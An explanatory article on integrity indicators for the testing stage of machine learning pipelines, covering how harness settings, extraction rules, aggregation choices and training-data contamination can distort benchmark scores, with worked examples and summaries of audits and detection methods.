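# Integrity indicators for the testing and evaluation stage of machine learning pipelines

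## The testing stage and what an integrity indicator is

In machine learning, a program called a model learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Developers build a model in a pipeline, in which they collect and clean data, fit the model to it (training), measure how well the fitted model does (testing) and put it to use (deployment). An integrity indicator for the testing stage is a sign that helps people judge whether a test score was produced the way its publisher claims.

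Developers usually divide the available data into three sets. During training, the learning algorithm compares the model's outputs on the training set with the known answers and adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring the two closer. Developers use the validation set to choose between versions of the model and to decide when to stop training. They keep the test set out of all these decisions and use it at the end to estimate how well the model will perform on new data. A model that performs far better on its training set than on its test set has probably overfitted, meaning it has learned peculiarities of the training examples that do not recur elsewhere. Some authors swap the names "validation" and "test", which matters little as long as the final set has played no part in any earlier choice.

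*Technologies for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Toreini, Aitken and colleagues, 2020) divides the pipeline more finely, into data collection, data preparation, feature engineering, training, testing and inference, and calls it a chain of trust because the stages depend on one another. In the paper, testing means evaluating the trained model on some metric, such as the share of test items that it labels correctly. Somebody also has to choose the items, write the software that feeds them to the model, decide what counts as a right answer and publish the score. For integrity purposes, the testing stage includes everything that people do to a trained model to produce and report a score.

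Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, describe a stage that takes the trained model and produces a verification result, which should let potential users judge whether the model suits their purpose. In *Evaluate*, part of an Australian government standard for AI systems, formal testing is the phase in which the system has a fixed version and the outcome determines whether it goes into production. A wrong score at this point can put a bad system into production or keep a good one out.

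### The score as the output of a chain

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items together with rules for running and scoring them. People tend to treat its scores as stable facts about a model. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, argue that this overlooks most of the machinery that produces the number. Their subject is large language models, which learn from great quantities of text and answer in text, and they write the score S of a model m as a nest of functions, each working on the output of the one inside it:

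S = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

The formula reads from the inside out.

- D is the dataset: the questions, the range of tasks they cover, and the gold labels, which are the answers that the test treats as correct.
- P is the prompt specification. It turns each question into the text that the model receives, with instructions, worked examples, formatting marks and a required form of answer.
- I is inference, the actual running of the model on those prompts. It includes the rule for picking each next piece of text (decoding), the maximum length of a response, and any stop sequence, a string of characters at which generation halts. Toreini and colleagues use "inference" for the model's working life after testing; in this formula it means only the run during the test.
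- E is extraction and scoring. Software finds the answer in the model's response and a grader decides if it is correct. The grader may be a string match, a suite of software tests, another language model or a person.
- A is aggregation, the rule that combines the results on single questions and tasks into one figure.

Any of the five other letters in the formula can change S while the model, m, stays the same, and a reader who sees only S cannot tell which one changed. Berriche and colleagues break the four steps after the dataset into nine settings that a tester has to fix: prompt template and chat formatting; decoding, maximum length and stop sequences; extraction rule, scoring rule and denominator policy (which responses count in the total); and the aggregation rule. They define a failure mode as a recurring feature of the procedure that can change scores without a change in the model's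 capability. In the cybersecurity benchmarks they audited, one such feature could shift a model's score by more than 80 percentage points.

The work needed to repair a fault also depends on where it occurs in the chain. If the fault is in E or A and someone kept the raw responses, the tester can score them again and see exactly how much the fault changed the results. A fault in P or I affects the responses themselves, so the tester must run the model again.

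### A constructed example

In a hypothetical example, a model takes a test of 200 questions and works out the right answer to 160 of them, so a sound procedure would report 80%. The harness, the software that presents the questions and collects the responses, has an output limit too short for this model and cuts off 10 of the responses before the model states its correct answer. The grader rejects another 6 correct answers because the gold labels for those questions are wrong. That leaves 144 accepted answers.

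| Procedure | Accepted answers | Questions counted | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 160 | 200 | 80% |
| Output limit too short | 150 | 200 | 75% |
| Wrong gold labels | 154 | 200 | 77% |
| Both faults | 144 | 200 | 72% |
| Both faults, cut-off answers dropped from the total | 144 | 190 | 75.8% |

The data, the training and the model are the same in every row. Even the most thorough inspection of the training run would find nothing wrong, which is one reason training and testing need separate checks.

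Dropping unfinished answers from the total, as in the last row, brings the score closer to 80% only because those answers happened to be correct. If the limit had instead cut off 10 of the model's 40 wrong answers, and the labels had been sound, dropping them would have given 160 of 190, or 84.2%, which is higher than the correct score of 80%.

Faults can also cancel each other out. If wrong gold labels had given credit to 16 wrong answers in the same run, the report would have shown 160 of 200 and matched the true figure by accident. A correct score therefore does not prove that the procedure was sound. Integrity checks have to examine the procedure itself, because nobody knows the true figure beforehand.

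### Integrity, validity, reliability and security

A test has integrity if the procedure did what its publisher claims it did, so integrity is relative to a claim. Suppose the documentation of the constructed test had stated the output limit and warned that unfinished answers count as wrong. The 10 lost answers would then follow from the rules, and any complaint about the result would be a complaint about the rules. If the documentation had said that the model could answer at any length, the same 10 lost answers would be an integrity fault. If it hadn't mentioned length, which is probably common, there would be no claim to check the procedure against. Berriche and colleagues handle this case in their audit by reconstructing two pipelines for each benchmark, one from the documentation and one from the released software. They record where the two pipelines differ and, separately, which choices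 neither source specifies.

*Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) follows the psychometrician Samuel Messick in treating validity as a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. An interpretation is valid to the degree that evidence and theory support it. The paper also uses the work of Michael Kane, who breaks an interpretation into a series of inferences that each need their own evidence, starting with the inference from a piece of work to a score. For example, an agent might produce a script and also change the state of a computer system by running it, while the scoring checks only whether the script runs. The score is then no evidence about the state of the system, let alone about whether the agent is competent at the job. Integrity mostly concerns this first inference. The later inferences depend on it, but they still have to be argued for even when it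 holds.

Reliability means that the procedure gives much the same result when somebody repeats it. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) sets out the usual scheme of measurement theory, in which random errors that vary between repetitions reduce reliability and systematic errors reduce validity. The output limit in the constructed example could cut off the same 10 answers on every run. The test would then return 72% each time, which is reliable but wrong. A psychometrician would call this a validity problem, with some justification. Treating integrity separately is still useful in practice, because a tester can find a short output limit by reading logs and fix it in an afternoon, while a dispute over whether multiple-choice questions measure skill at security work may never end. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that a benchmark can reproduce its score and still cover too little of what it is supposed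 to measure.

Security means that nobody tampered with the items, the model, the responses or the records. Tampering nearly always destroys integrity, but integrity can also fail without it, as in the constructed example. A fault affects the score in the same way whether it is accidental or deliberate. A developer who picks the short output limit to make a rival's model look bad gets the same 72% as one who never thought about the limit.

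Published usage does not keep these words apart so neatly. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, describe a benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit body for AI benchmarks, which tests whether chatbots resist prompts meant to draw out dangerous, illegal or undesirable responses. Their section on testing integrity speaks of "methodological integrity", which ensures that a benchmark accurately measures and presents the qualities it purports to measure, and poses four questions:

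- Correctness: is there a bias in the scores that nobody has noticed, or that somebody has kept quiet?
- Comprehensiveness: might a sensible reader credit the benchmark with covering a use, or a trait of the system, that it leaves out?
- Consistency: do the scores scatter too widely for the use that people are meant to make of them?
- Intelligibility: can a sensible reader tell which traits of the system the benchmark picks out, and for which uses?

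The question on correctness comes closest to integrity in the narrow sense. Consistency is the same as reliability, and comprehensiveness and intelligibility belong largely to validity, because they concern what readers will conclude. The broad sense of integrity suits a body that has to defend a whole benchmark, but it is less useful to someone trying to find out what went wrong with one score.

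Ghosh and colleagues accompany the list with a registry of failure modes, which gives possible countermeasures for each and marks whether the benchmark has adopted them. For example, one risk is that prompts come from public sources that developers also train on. According to the registry, the benchmark has adopted the countermeasure of avoiding public sources, but not that of searching the web for the prompts. The benchmark's rules also require an advertised system to keep the system prompt (its standing instructions), weights and safety features it had during testing. A violation, whether accidental or intentional, can lead to a permanent ban.

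### What counts as an indicator

The phrase "integrity indicator" appears to have no published definition in machine learning evaluation, and similar terms mean other things. The "Integrity Score" in *AgentAudit* (2026) rates the behaviour of an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools. For example, an agent loses points for needlessly calling a weather tool before the flight tool, even if its answer is right. In DataEval's *Data Integrity*, "data integrity" means that a dataset has no redundant, corrupted or statistically anomalous entries.

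The closest match comes from Tian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Evaluation of AI Agents for Investment Research*. They give each test record a performance score and, apart from it, a "validity indicator" v, which is 1 if the record passes four checks and 0 otherwise:

v = h(I) × h(R) × h(E) × h(G)

Each h is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The letters here stand for the checks and are unrelated to those in the chain formula. I, input integrity, requires that the task, the agent's run, the grading criteria and the reference information belong together. R requires that the reference information be correct, from a proper source and from the right period. E requires that the agent's final output and action log be present and consistent. G requires that the grades follow the scoring rules and agree with the reasons given for them. A failure in any of the first three checks delays scoring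 until someone has investigated it. Across 186 records from three agents on 62 tasks, the input check never failed, the reference check failed in 35 records (18.8%), the evidence check in 28 (15.1%) and the grading check in 90 (48.4%). The team resolved all the failures before accepting the scores. These rates come from a single test bed and may not hold elsewhere, but they suggest that grading faults are not rare even where people are looking for them.

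Tian and colleagues say that their checks establish that prescribed requirements were met, but do not guarantee that every grade is correct. Such compliance is integrity in the narrow sense, whatever the indicator is called. Validity scales in personality questionnaires are similar, in that they detect careless or dishonest answering and do not measure any trait of the person.

As a working definition, an integrity indicator is an observable sign, measured in a stated way, that gives evidence about whether a test procedure produced the score reported for it. A useful indicator needs a quantity to measure, a threshold for raising an alarm, and some knowledge of its false alarms (sound tests it flags) and misses (faulty tests it does not flag).

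A simple example is the first-party flag in *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for reporting test results. The flag is based on who reported a given score, and it is 1 if every report comes from the model's own developer. Many developers report their scores honestly, so the flag will give many false alarms if it is used as a sign of a faulty test. It will also miss a fault that an outside tester reproduces by running the same flawed harness. A companion flag, meant to show that several parties reported the score, is 1 when more than one record reports it. Two records from the same developer would therefore also set this flag to 1, unless someone merges duplicates first.

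For the output limit in the constructed example, a tester could measure the share of responses that end exactly at the limit and set the alarm threshold at 1%. At least 10 of the 200 responses (5%) do, so the alarm goes off. It would also go off for a model that states its answer early and then keeps writing until the limit, which doesn't lower its score. It would not go off if a service between the model and the harness had shortened the responses before they reached the limit. It also cannot detect the 6 answers lost to wrong gold labels, which need a separate indicator.

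The rarer a fault is, the smaller the share of alarms that are justified. In another invented example, 10 of 100 test runs are faulty. An indicator that detects 80% of faulty runs and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones will raise 17 alarms, of which 8 are justified. Of the 83 runs that pass, 2 are faulty. A higher threshold for raising an alarm would reduce the false alarms but let more faulty runs through.

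In a real example from Tian and colleagues, two language models graded the same work independently, and a human expert reviewed the grade when they disagreed substantially. Of 484 pairs of grades, 236 went to review, and 35 of those (about one in seven) had proposed corrections. A referral was therefore a weak sign of a wrong grade, but an easy way to decide where an expert should look. Wrong grades can also escape review when both models make the same mistake.

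Whether a fault is accidental or deliberate matters most for an indicator's miss rate. Somebody who wants a better score and knows the threshold can stay just under it, while an accidental fault does not adapt to the indicator. A miss rate measured on accidental faults therefore underestimates the miss rate for deliberate ones.

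## Test items the model has already seen

A test score estimates how a model will perform on new data only if the test items are new to the model. Leakage occurs when information that would be unavailable in real use reaches the model and inflates its score. Contamination is a form of leakage in which test items, or close copies of them, appear in the model's training data or in material it can look up during the test.

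### How items and answers reach the model

Leakage is an old problem in machine learning. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, gathered 22 papers that documented errors in the use of machine learning across 17 scientific fields. All 22 reported leakage, and the errors affected 294 studies in total. Kapoor and Narayanan treat that count as a lower bound, partly because most of the reviews had looked only at the text of the studies and not at their code. They distinguish eight types:

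- No test set: researchers score the model on the data it trained on.
- Preprocessing on all the data: researchers prepare the data before splitting it. For example, they may copy records of a rare disease to balance the dataset, and copies of the same record then end up in both the training set and the test set.
- Feature selection on all the data: researchers choose the model's input variables by checking which ones predict the outcome, and they include the test set in that check.
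- Duplicates: the same record appears in both sets by accident.
- Illegitimate features: an input gives away the label. One study predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether the patient took drugs for high blood pressure.
- Records from the future: a forecasting model trains on data from later dates than the data it has to predict.
- Dependence between the sets: a study of tissue images used different images of the same patients for training and testing, although its claim was about new patients.
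- Sampling bias: a study of autism left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

Sampling bias is leakage only in a loose sense, since no test information reaches the model, but it inflates the score in the same way. Kapoor and Narayanan also reran published work on predicting civil wars. Every paper in their review that claimed complex models were far better than older statistical methods failed to reproduce because of leakage. After they corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better than decades-old logistic regression.

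Test items can reach the training data of large language models by two more routes. Developers train these models on web text, which can include benchmarks that researchers publish online. It can also include copies. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) reports that people quickly copy new benchmarks into code repositories, forums and derived datasets, so a developer who leaves out the original file may still train on the copies. The paper cites searches that flagged over 90% of the examples in some benchmarks for GPT-3 (2020) and over 16% of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, for Llama 2 (2023). Both figures are old and depend on how much shared text counts as a match.

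An agent with web access can also look up answers during the test. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, ran 40 search queries about 20 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models repair real software bugs. For 35 of the queries, the first ten results included a page related to the task. The accepted solution was directly reachable through 7 queries and partly reachable through 23. These figures describe what an agent could find with one search service on one day, and they don't show that any agent copied a solution.

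### How much memorised items raise the score

A benchmark can be contaminated even when training works as intended. A developer might lawfully collect accurate text that happens to include a public benchmark with correct answers, and the model would learn those answers along with everything else. An inspector who checked the data for errors and licences would find nothing wrong. Yet the publisher of the score would be claiming that it shows performance on new questions, when the model had already seen many of them in training. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about large language models, reports that larger models are more sensitive to contamination.

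Let a be the model's true accuracy on new items and c the share of test items that it has memorised. The model answers all the memorised items correctly and a share a of the others, so its score is

S = c + (1 − c)a

A model with a true accuracy of a = 60% that has memorised c = 20% of the test items scores 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 68%. The inflation is c(1 − a), so weaker models gain more from the same share of memorised items. A model with a true accuracy of 90% would rise only to 92%. Contamination can therefore reverse a ranking. The 60% model would score higher than an uncontaminated model with a true accuracy of 65%.

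The formula assumes that the memorised items are as hard for the model as the rest. The model's score stays at 60% if it would have solved all of them anyway, and rises to 80% if it would have failed all of them.

c can also be lower than the share of items that were in the training data, since models do not memorise everything they see. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, trained a small open model on half of the questions from six benchmarks, with worked answers from a stronger model. It averaged 47.2%, against 38.4% for a version trained only on other questions. Solving the formula for c gives about 14%, even though the model had trained on half of the questions.

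### Searching the training data

The most direct indicator is a text overlap search. The tester breaks each test item into short runs of consecutive words, searches the training data for them and flags the item if enough of them appear. This requires access to the training data, which most commercial developers keep private. The search also raises false alarms when an item quotes a well-known text, because the training data may contain the passage without the question or the answer. It misses test items that appear in the training data only as paraphrases or translations.

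Semantic matching is meant to find test items that appear in the training data in different words. Another model converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The tester then examines the training texts whose embeddings are closest to each test item's. This requires access to the training data and much more computing than matching exact wording. The similarity threshold for flagging an item is also harder to defend. Two maths problems about trains may have very similar embeddings even though knowing the answer to one doesn't help with the other, and people can reasonably disagree about when training on a similar problem stops being ordinary practice and becomes contamination.

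Benchmark creators can prepare for contamination by putting a canary string, a long random sequence of characters, in every file. Model developers can then filter out any document that contains the string. If a model can complete the string from its first half, some document with the string was almost certainly in its training data. An outsider needs only access to the model to check this. But the check misses any copy of the questions that lacks the string, such as a forum post that quotes one item, and a developer who wants to train on the benchmark can delete the string. A completed string also doesn't show that the model learned any answers.

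### Looking for traces in the model

When the training data are out of reach, auditors look for signs of memory in the model's behaviour. An influential early method came from Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*. It uses the order in which a benchmark's public file lists its items. If that order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file should find it no more probable than any other order. The test has four steps:

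1. Divide the file into shards, which are groups of consecutive items (Oren and colleagues used 50).
2. Compute the log probability that the model assigns to each shard in its published order.
3. Shuffle the items within each shard about 50 times and average the log probabilities of the shuffled versions.
4. Subtract that average from the figure for the published order, and use a t-test to check whether the differences are above zero by more than chance would explain.

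Oren and colleagues tried the test on a 1.4-billion-parameter model they had trained on ordinary text plus ten test sets, most of them cut to about 1,000 items. The test clearly detected every set that appeared ten or more times in the training data, but it was unreliable for sets that appeared only once or a few times. They then examined four public models and found little evidence of widespread contamination.

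*MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the same test to multilingual benchmarks and flagged every model but one. The difference may be real, or it may come from the test's assumption that the order of items is arbitrary. Oren and colleagues ensured this by shuffling their planted sets beforehand, but published files often have some structure. XQuAD, one of the flagged benchmarks, groups questions by the passage they refer to, and even a clean model could assign a higher probability to grouped questions than to scattered ones. The test can also miss contamination if the developer shuffled the items before training, and it requires log probabilities, which many commercial services no longer provide.

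Later detectors use other evidence that a model has seen the test items. LLM Dataset Inference compares how well the model predicts the suspect items with how well it predicts a reference set it has definitely not seen. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference creates its own reference set by having another model imitate the suspect text. CoDeC puts another item from the same benchmark before each test item and measures whether the model then predicts the test item better. The added item usually helps with unfamiliar material and helps less, or even hurts, with memorised material.

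Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested these three detectors on 25 models. Only 201 of 335 outcomes (60%) were correct, counting inconclusive results as failures. Each detector failed for its own reason:

- LLM Dataset Inference raised false alarms. It flagged the training portions of MMLU and of DROP, a reading test, for all three sizes of OLMo 2, a model that had trained on neither. Zarzecki and colleagues suspect that the portion they used as a reference differed in style or difficulty from the suspect portion, and that the detector picked up this difference.
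- Post-Hoc Dataset Inference had too little text to work with. When its imitation writer learned from only 2,000 documents per dataset, the imitations were easy to tell from real text and 12 of 32 outcomes were correct. With nearly all the available text, 23 were.
- CoDeC could not separate similar datasets. On four collections of text it flagged both the portion that the models had trained on and the portion that they had not, every time. It was right in 16 of 32 cases, exactly what a detector would get by always answering "seen".

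Commercial models are even harder to check, because an auditor often sees only the text they produce. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) adapts CoDeC's idea to this situation. The auditor gives a model the start of a document and checks whether it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) exactly, first without and then with related documents in front. The added documents mostly correct wrong predictions when the text is unfamiliar, and mostly make correct predictions wrong when the model has memorised it. Across 11 open models, the method caught about 89% of the datasets used in training, at a false alarm rate of 5%.

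The method did much worse on five leading models offered as online services. Two Claude models answered as chat assistants instead of continuing the text, so Lau and colleagues call the audit of those two unreliable. For the other three, two from DeepSeek and one from Kimi, datasets that were probably in the training data scored close to material from 2026. MMLU scored no higher than the recent material for any of the five. Lau and colleagues think this is because the models already predict nearly every token of familiar kinds of text, so the added documents can change few predictions. If they're right, the method gets weaker as models improve.

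These experiments mostly concern developers who weren't hiding anything. Wang and colleagues tested ten detectors on models they had deliberately contaminated. They report AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen seen question above an unseen one. Guessing gives 50%. The best detector initially reached 89%. After brief further training with reinforcement learning on clean questions, detection scores fell across all methods and benchmarks. The contaminated model kept much of its advantage, averaging 45.6% against 40.5% for a clean model with the same further training. When they contaminated an advanced reasoning model as the last step, almost all detectors did little better than guessing.

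### Why a negative result is weak evidence

A detector that finds nothing may have examined a clean benchmark, or it may have been too weak to notice the contamination. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, show how to tell how weak it was. They define a detector's efficacy, e, as the difference between its average score on seen items and its average score on clean items, divided by the standard deviation among clean items. An auditor can estimate e beforehand from items whose status is known. If the audit covers m items and has a false alarm rate of 5%, the smallest exposed share that it will detect 80% of the time is roughly

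α_min ≈ 2.486 / (e√m)

For a test of 200 items and a detector with an efficacy of 0.5, the formula gives a share of 2.486 / (0.5 × 14.14), or about 35%. The table applies the same approximation to other shares, for a model whose true accuracy is 60%.

| Share of items exposed | Score if the model memorised them all | Chance that the audit raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 62% | 10% |
| 10% | 64% | 17% |
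| 20% | 68% | 41% |
| 35% | 74% | 80% |
| 50% | 80% | 97% |

The audit would thus miss the eight-point inflation in the earlier example more often than it caught it. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model saw 20% of the items and a 50% chance that the test is clean. A negative result should lower the first probability only to about 38%. The audit would need about 620 items, more than many benchmarks have, to have an 80% chance of detecting this level of exposure.

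Even these figures may be too favourable. Shihab and colleagues found that the formula prescribed the wrong number of items in all nine settings that had passed their validity checks, because the approximation breaks down for small samples. They recommend simulating the actual test instead. They also planted benchmark items in a model's training data and found that paraphrases left a weaker trace than exact copies. *EvalSafetyGap* points out that a benchmark that is clean today may appear in a later web crawl, so a negative result can go out of date.

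Zarzecki and colleagues think that transparent records of the training data are still the most reliable basis for claiming that a benchmark is clean, and that statistical detectors are supporting evidence.

### Comparing old items with new ones

Testers can measure the inflation in a model's scores, without determining what it remembers, by writing new items in the same way as the old ones and comparing its scores on both. This needs no access to training data or probabilities. They can also save work by using items that already carry dates, such as competition problems or bug reports, and comparing scores on items from before and after the model's training data ends.

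The comparison depends on how well the old and new items match in difficulty. Harder new items will make a clean model look contaminated, while easier ones will hide contamination. Recent items aren't necessarily new, since people who write problems often reuse old ones. Some developers also don't publish the cutoff date for their training data, as Lau and colleagues found for Kimi-k2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

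Small samples are a problem here too. If a model scores 68% on 200 old items and 60% on 200 new ones, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −1 to +17 percentage points, which is compatible with no inflation.

In a 2026 audit of agent leaderboards, Yang and colleagues tried to match benchmark tasks with controls more closely. They paired 199 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which draws on public software projects, with bug fixes from the same projects that were not in the benchmark. The two fixes in each pair were dated within a year of each other and had similar lengths and complexity. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash then had to name up to three files that a programmer would need to change, given only the project's name and a description of the bug. A model that remembers the benchmark should do better on its tasks than on the controls.

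Some descriptions named the right file, in 63 of the benchmark tasks and 57 of the controls. Yang and colleagues removed both members of any affected pair and, after one further exclusion, had 100 pairs left. GPT-4.1 found a correct file in 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the controls, a gap of ten points (95% interval −3 to +23). For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the gap was seven points (−7 to +21).

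Yang and colleagues call the result inconclusive, which seems right. The intervals are consistent with both no effect and a large one. The models may also have trained on the controls, which were public too, and this would shrink the gap. The benchmark's makers had selected its tasks for clear descriptions, which could widen the gap without any memorisation.

A second probe asked the models to reproduce lines from the accepted fix. Before interpreting the results, Yang and colleagues compared their automatic scorer with human judgments. In the sample they checked, the scorer had missed both genuine reproductions by DeepSeek-V4-Flash and two of the three by GPT-4.1. They drew no conclusion about memorisation from the probe.

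The audit also examined the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which ranks AI agents on several benchmarks. For each of nine configurations (a benchmark paired with the agent software that runs it), Yang and colleagues assessed three routes by which test material could reach the model: exposure in training, retrieval during the test, and leakage through the test software, for example when a prompt contains the answer. They rated a route as closed only if complete evidence showed that it was blocked. None of the 27 assessments met that standard. Seven configurations were fully open to retrieval during the test, and the other two were partly open.

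A route can be open without anything having leaked through it. Yang and colleagues confirmed incidents in four configurations, all through the test software, and one of those was historical. Confirming them required a lot of judgment, since the two raters initially agreed on the incidents in only four of the nine configurations.

### Sealed test sets

The strongest protection is to keep developers from seeing the items. The owner of a sealed test set stores the items privately, runs submitted models on them and publishes only the scores. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched such a programme, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). NIST's road map (2026) describes a neutral host for tests on unpublished data. Organisations supply a dataset and a task, and developers volunteer their models.

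AITE is still small. It started with results from a single model and three tests, which NIST's *AITE Overview* lists with their sizes and scoring measures:

| Task | Trials | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Control of quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices) from images | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking of human genome variants from images | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognition of public safety events in images | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

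NIST plans to expand in four phases, eventually to hundreds of tasks, datasets and domains. For now, NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting results on these tasks to carry over to new data and tasks.

Sealing a test makes contamination unlikely but doesn't rule it out. The organisation that supplied the data may have published some of it earlier. If a model runs on its developer's servers, every test run sends the items there, and the test's owner has to trust the developer not to keep them. Developers who submit repeatedly can also use the scores to tune a model to the test.

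Keeping test items secret also prevents outsiders from checking them for faults. Tian and colleagues found problems with the reference information in almost a fifth of their test records, which they could do only because they had access to the records. When a test is sealed, only its owner can find wrong gold labels, ambiguous questions or duplicates. It is also difficult to search for overlap between the test and the training data, because the owner holds one, the developer holds the other, and neither wants to share. People who use the results no longer have to rely on the developer's honesty, but they have to trust the owner to check the test competently.

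NIST partly offsets this by publishing its test plans and reporting each score with its measure and uncertainty. Outsiders can then criticise the design of a test, but not its individual items. A test's owner could go further by showing the items to outside reviewers under a confidentiality agreement, or by retiring some items after each round and publishing them. Anyone could then check the gold labels of the retired items, but people may already have acted on the scores by then, and the owner has to keep paying for new items.

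## How the model is run

A model's score depends on how the tester runs the model, even when the test items are new to it. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026) observes that research has focused mainly on the content of benchmarks and much less on the software that runs them.

Berriche and colleagues examined this software in eight cybersecurity benchmarks, with 23 tasks and 48,662 questions in total. They ran ten language models: two commercial models (GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6), four general models with public weights, and four that specialise in cybersecurity. They identified 15 failure modes: two in the dataset, three in the prompt, three in inference, four in extraction and scoring, and three in aggregation. They checked every benchmark for every failure mode and found a fault in 34 of the 120 combinations, with at least two in each benchmark.

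Most of the effects were measured either by re-scoring stored responses or, for changes to the prompt or the inference settings, by collecting new ones (re-generation). New responses can also differ by chance, or because a company has updated the model without changing its name. Where a fault could not be isolated, the affected model was compared with the median of the unaffected models. This is weaker evidence, since the affected model might have scored lower even without the fault.

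The table shows the largest effect they found for six of the choices.

| Choice | Benchmark and model | One way | The other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt at the first line break, or let the model finish | RedSage-Bench, Qwen3.6 | 0.0% | 85.9% |
| Output limit of 5 tokens, or 16 | SecEval, GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 81.4% |
| Sampling settings in the software, or in the paper | CyberMetric, Primus-Merged | 17.2% | 57.2% |
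| Match the whole response, or only its beginning | RedSage-Bench, Primus-Merged | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Drop unreadable answers, or count them as wrong | CTI-Bench, Gemma-4 | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Read the written answer, or compare the probabilities of the options | RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4 | 45.7% | 86.6% |

These are extreme cases. The line-break rule and the 5-token limit each ruined the score of only one model in ten. The choice of matching rule changed eight models' scores, but by a median of only 1.3 percentage points.

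### From question to response

A prompt template can work for some models and fail for others. CyberMetric's template specifies the reply format "ANSWER: X", where X stands for a letter. Gemma-4 often repeated the placeholder and scored 4.0%, while Foundation-Sec returned nothing on 490 of 500 questions and scored 1.0%. The median score of the unaffected models was 91.9%. With a clearer instruction and the audit's other standard settings, Gemma-4 scored 95.2% and Foundation-Sec scored 85.2%.

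The harness also has to format the prompt as a conversation. Chat models learn from text in which special markers separate the user's words from the model's, so a harness that omits or misplaces the markers gives the model input unlike its training text. The two examples released with RedSage-Bench use incompatible formats. Berriche and colleagues did not measure the effect of the format separately.

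Sampling settings control how randomly the model chooses each token. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the most probable token, while higher temperatures let it take others more often. The CyberMetric paper gives a temperature of 1.0, but the released software sets none and in effect runs at zero. At zero, Primus-Merged tended to continue the text of the instructions without reaching an answer. The scores of eight of the ten models changed by three points or less. Even at zero, outputs can vary with how a provider groups requests for processing, according to *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies.

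SecEval limits output to five tokens, enough for a few letters. The service that ran GPT-5.4 accepts no limit below 16, so it rejected all 2,189 requests. The harness saved the error messages as answers, and the extraction software occasionally found an A, B, C or D in them. The resulting score of 0.3% contained no information about the model.

The choice of service can matter because two providers may run a model differently under the same name. One may allow shorter inputs than the other, or store the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory (quantisation). A bug in the serving software or a wrong chat format can also degrade the model. The Network's guide describes this as a particular risk for testers who host a model themselves, and notes that the damage is hard to see in an overall score.

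### How a stop sequence cost 85.9 points

RedSage-Bench's multiple-choice test tells the serving software to halt generation at the first line break. For a model that replies with a single letter, this is a sensible way to prevent unnecessary text. Qwen3.6 works differently, because it writes out its reasoning before it answers. The fault unfolded as follows:

1. The harness sent a question, with the line break as the stop sequence.
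2. Qwen3.6 began its reasoning and produced a line break before it had reached an answer.
3. The serving software halted generation, and the harness received an empty response.
4. The extraction software found no letter, so the question counted as wrong.

Qwen3.6 scored 0.0% on all five tasks. Berriche and colleagues then let the model finish, raised the output limit from 100 to 2,048 tokens, and removed the reasoning before extracting the answer. The average rose to 85.9%, with individual tasks between 81.4% and 90.1%. The gain should be attributed to the three changes together, because a 100-token limit could easily have cut off the reasoning even without the stop sequence. Removing the reasoning matters because the reasoning may mention the letters of options the model later rejects.

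Re-scoring could not have fixed this run because the stored responses contained no answers. A tester who had tried the harness only on models that answer immediately would have had no reason to suspect the setting.

### Finding the answer and counting the failures

Many harnesses find answers with a regular expression, a pattern that software looks for in text. The pattern has to cover every way a model might write its answer. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a pattern, used for a multilingual maths test, that treats every full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it. German uses the full stop to separate thousands, so the harness would read a correct answer of "1.000", meaning one thousand, as 1. Differences in scores between languages would then partly reflect how each language punctuates numbers.

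If the software finds no answer, the tester must decide whether the question still counts. Some benchmarks divide the number of correct answers by the number of readable answers, and others divide it by the number of questions. In one CTI-Bench task, where models assign software vulnerabilities to categories of weakness, Gemma-4 gave two readable answers to 1,000 questions. Both were correct, so its score is 100% by the first method and 0.2% by the second.

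Counting unreadable answers as wrong penalises a model for the extraction software's failures, but dropping them lets a model raise its score by answering only when it is confident. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) drops them because it considers them the model's own failures, caused by contradictory, extremely long or endlessly repetitive responses. That seems a better reason for counting them as wrong. The choice makes little difference in that study, because its software could read 98.7% of the responses in a manually checked sample.

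*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) also leaves unreadable answers out of its accuracy figures, but it reports the share of readable answers separately and explains that the two figures measure different things. Readers can then calculate the score over all answers, because c/n = (c/v) × (v/n). They can also work out the range of scores that perfect extraction could give. If the software made no mistakes in the answers it did extract, that range runs from c/n to c/n plus the share of unreadable answers. For Gemma-4, it is 0.2% to 100%.

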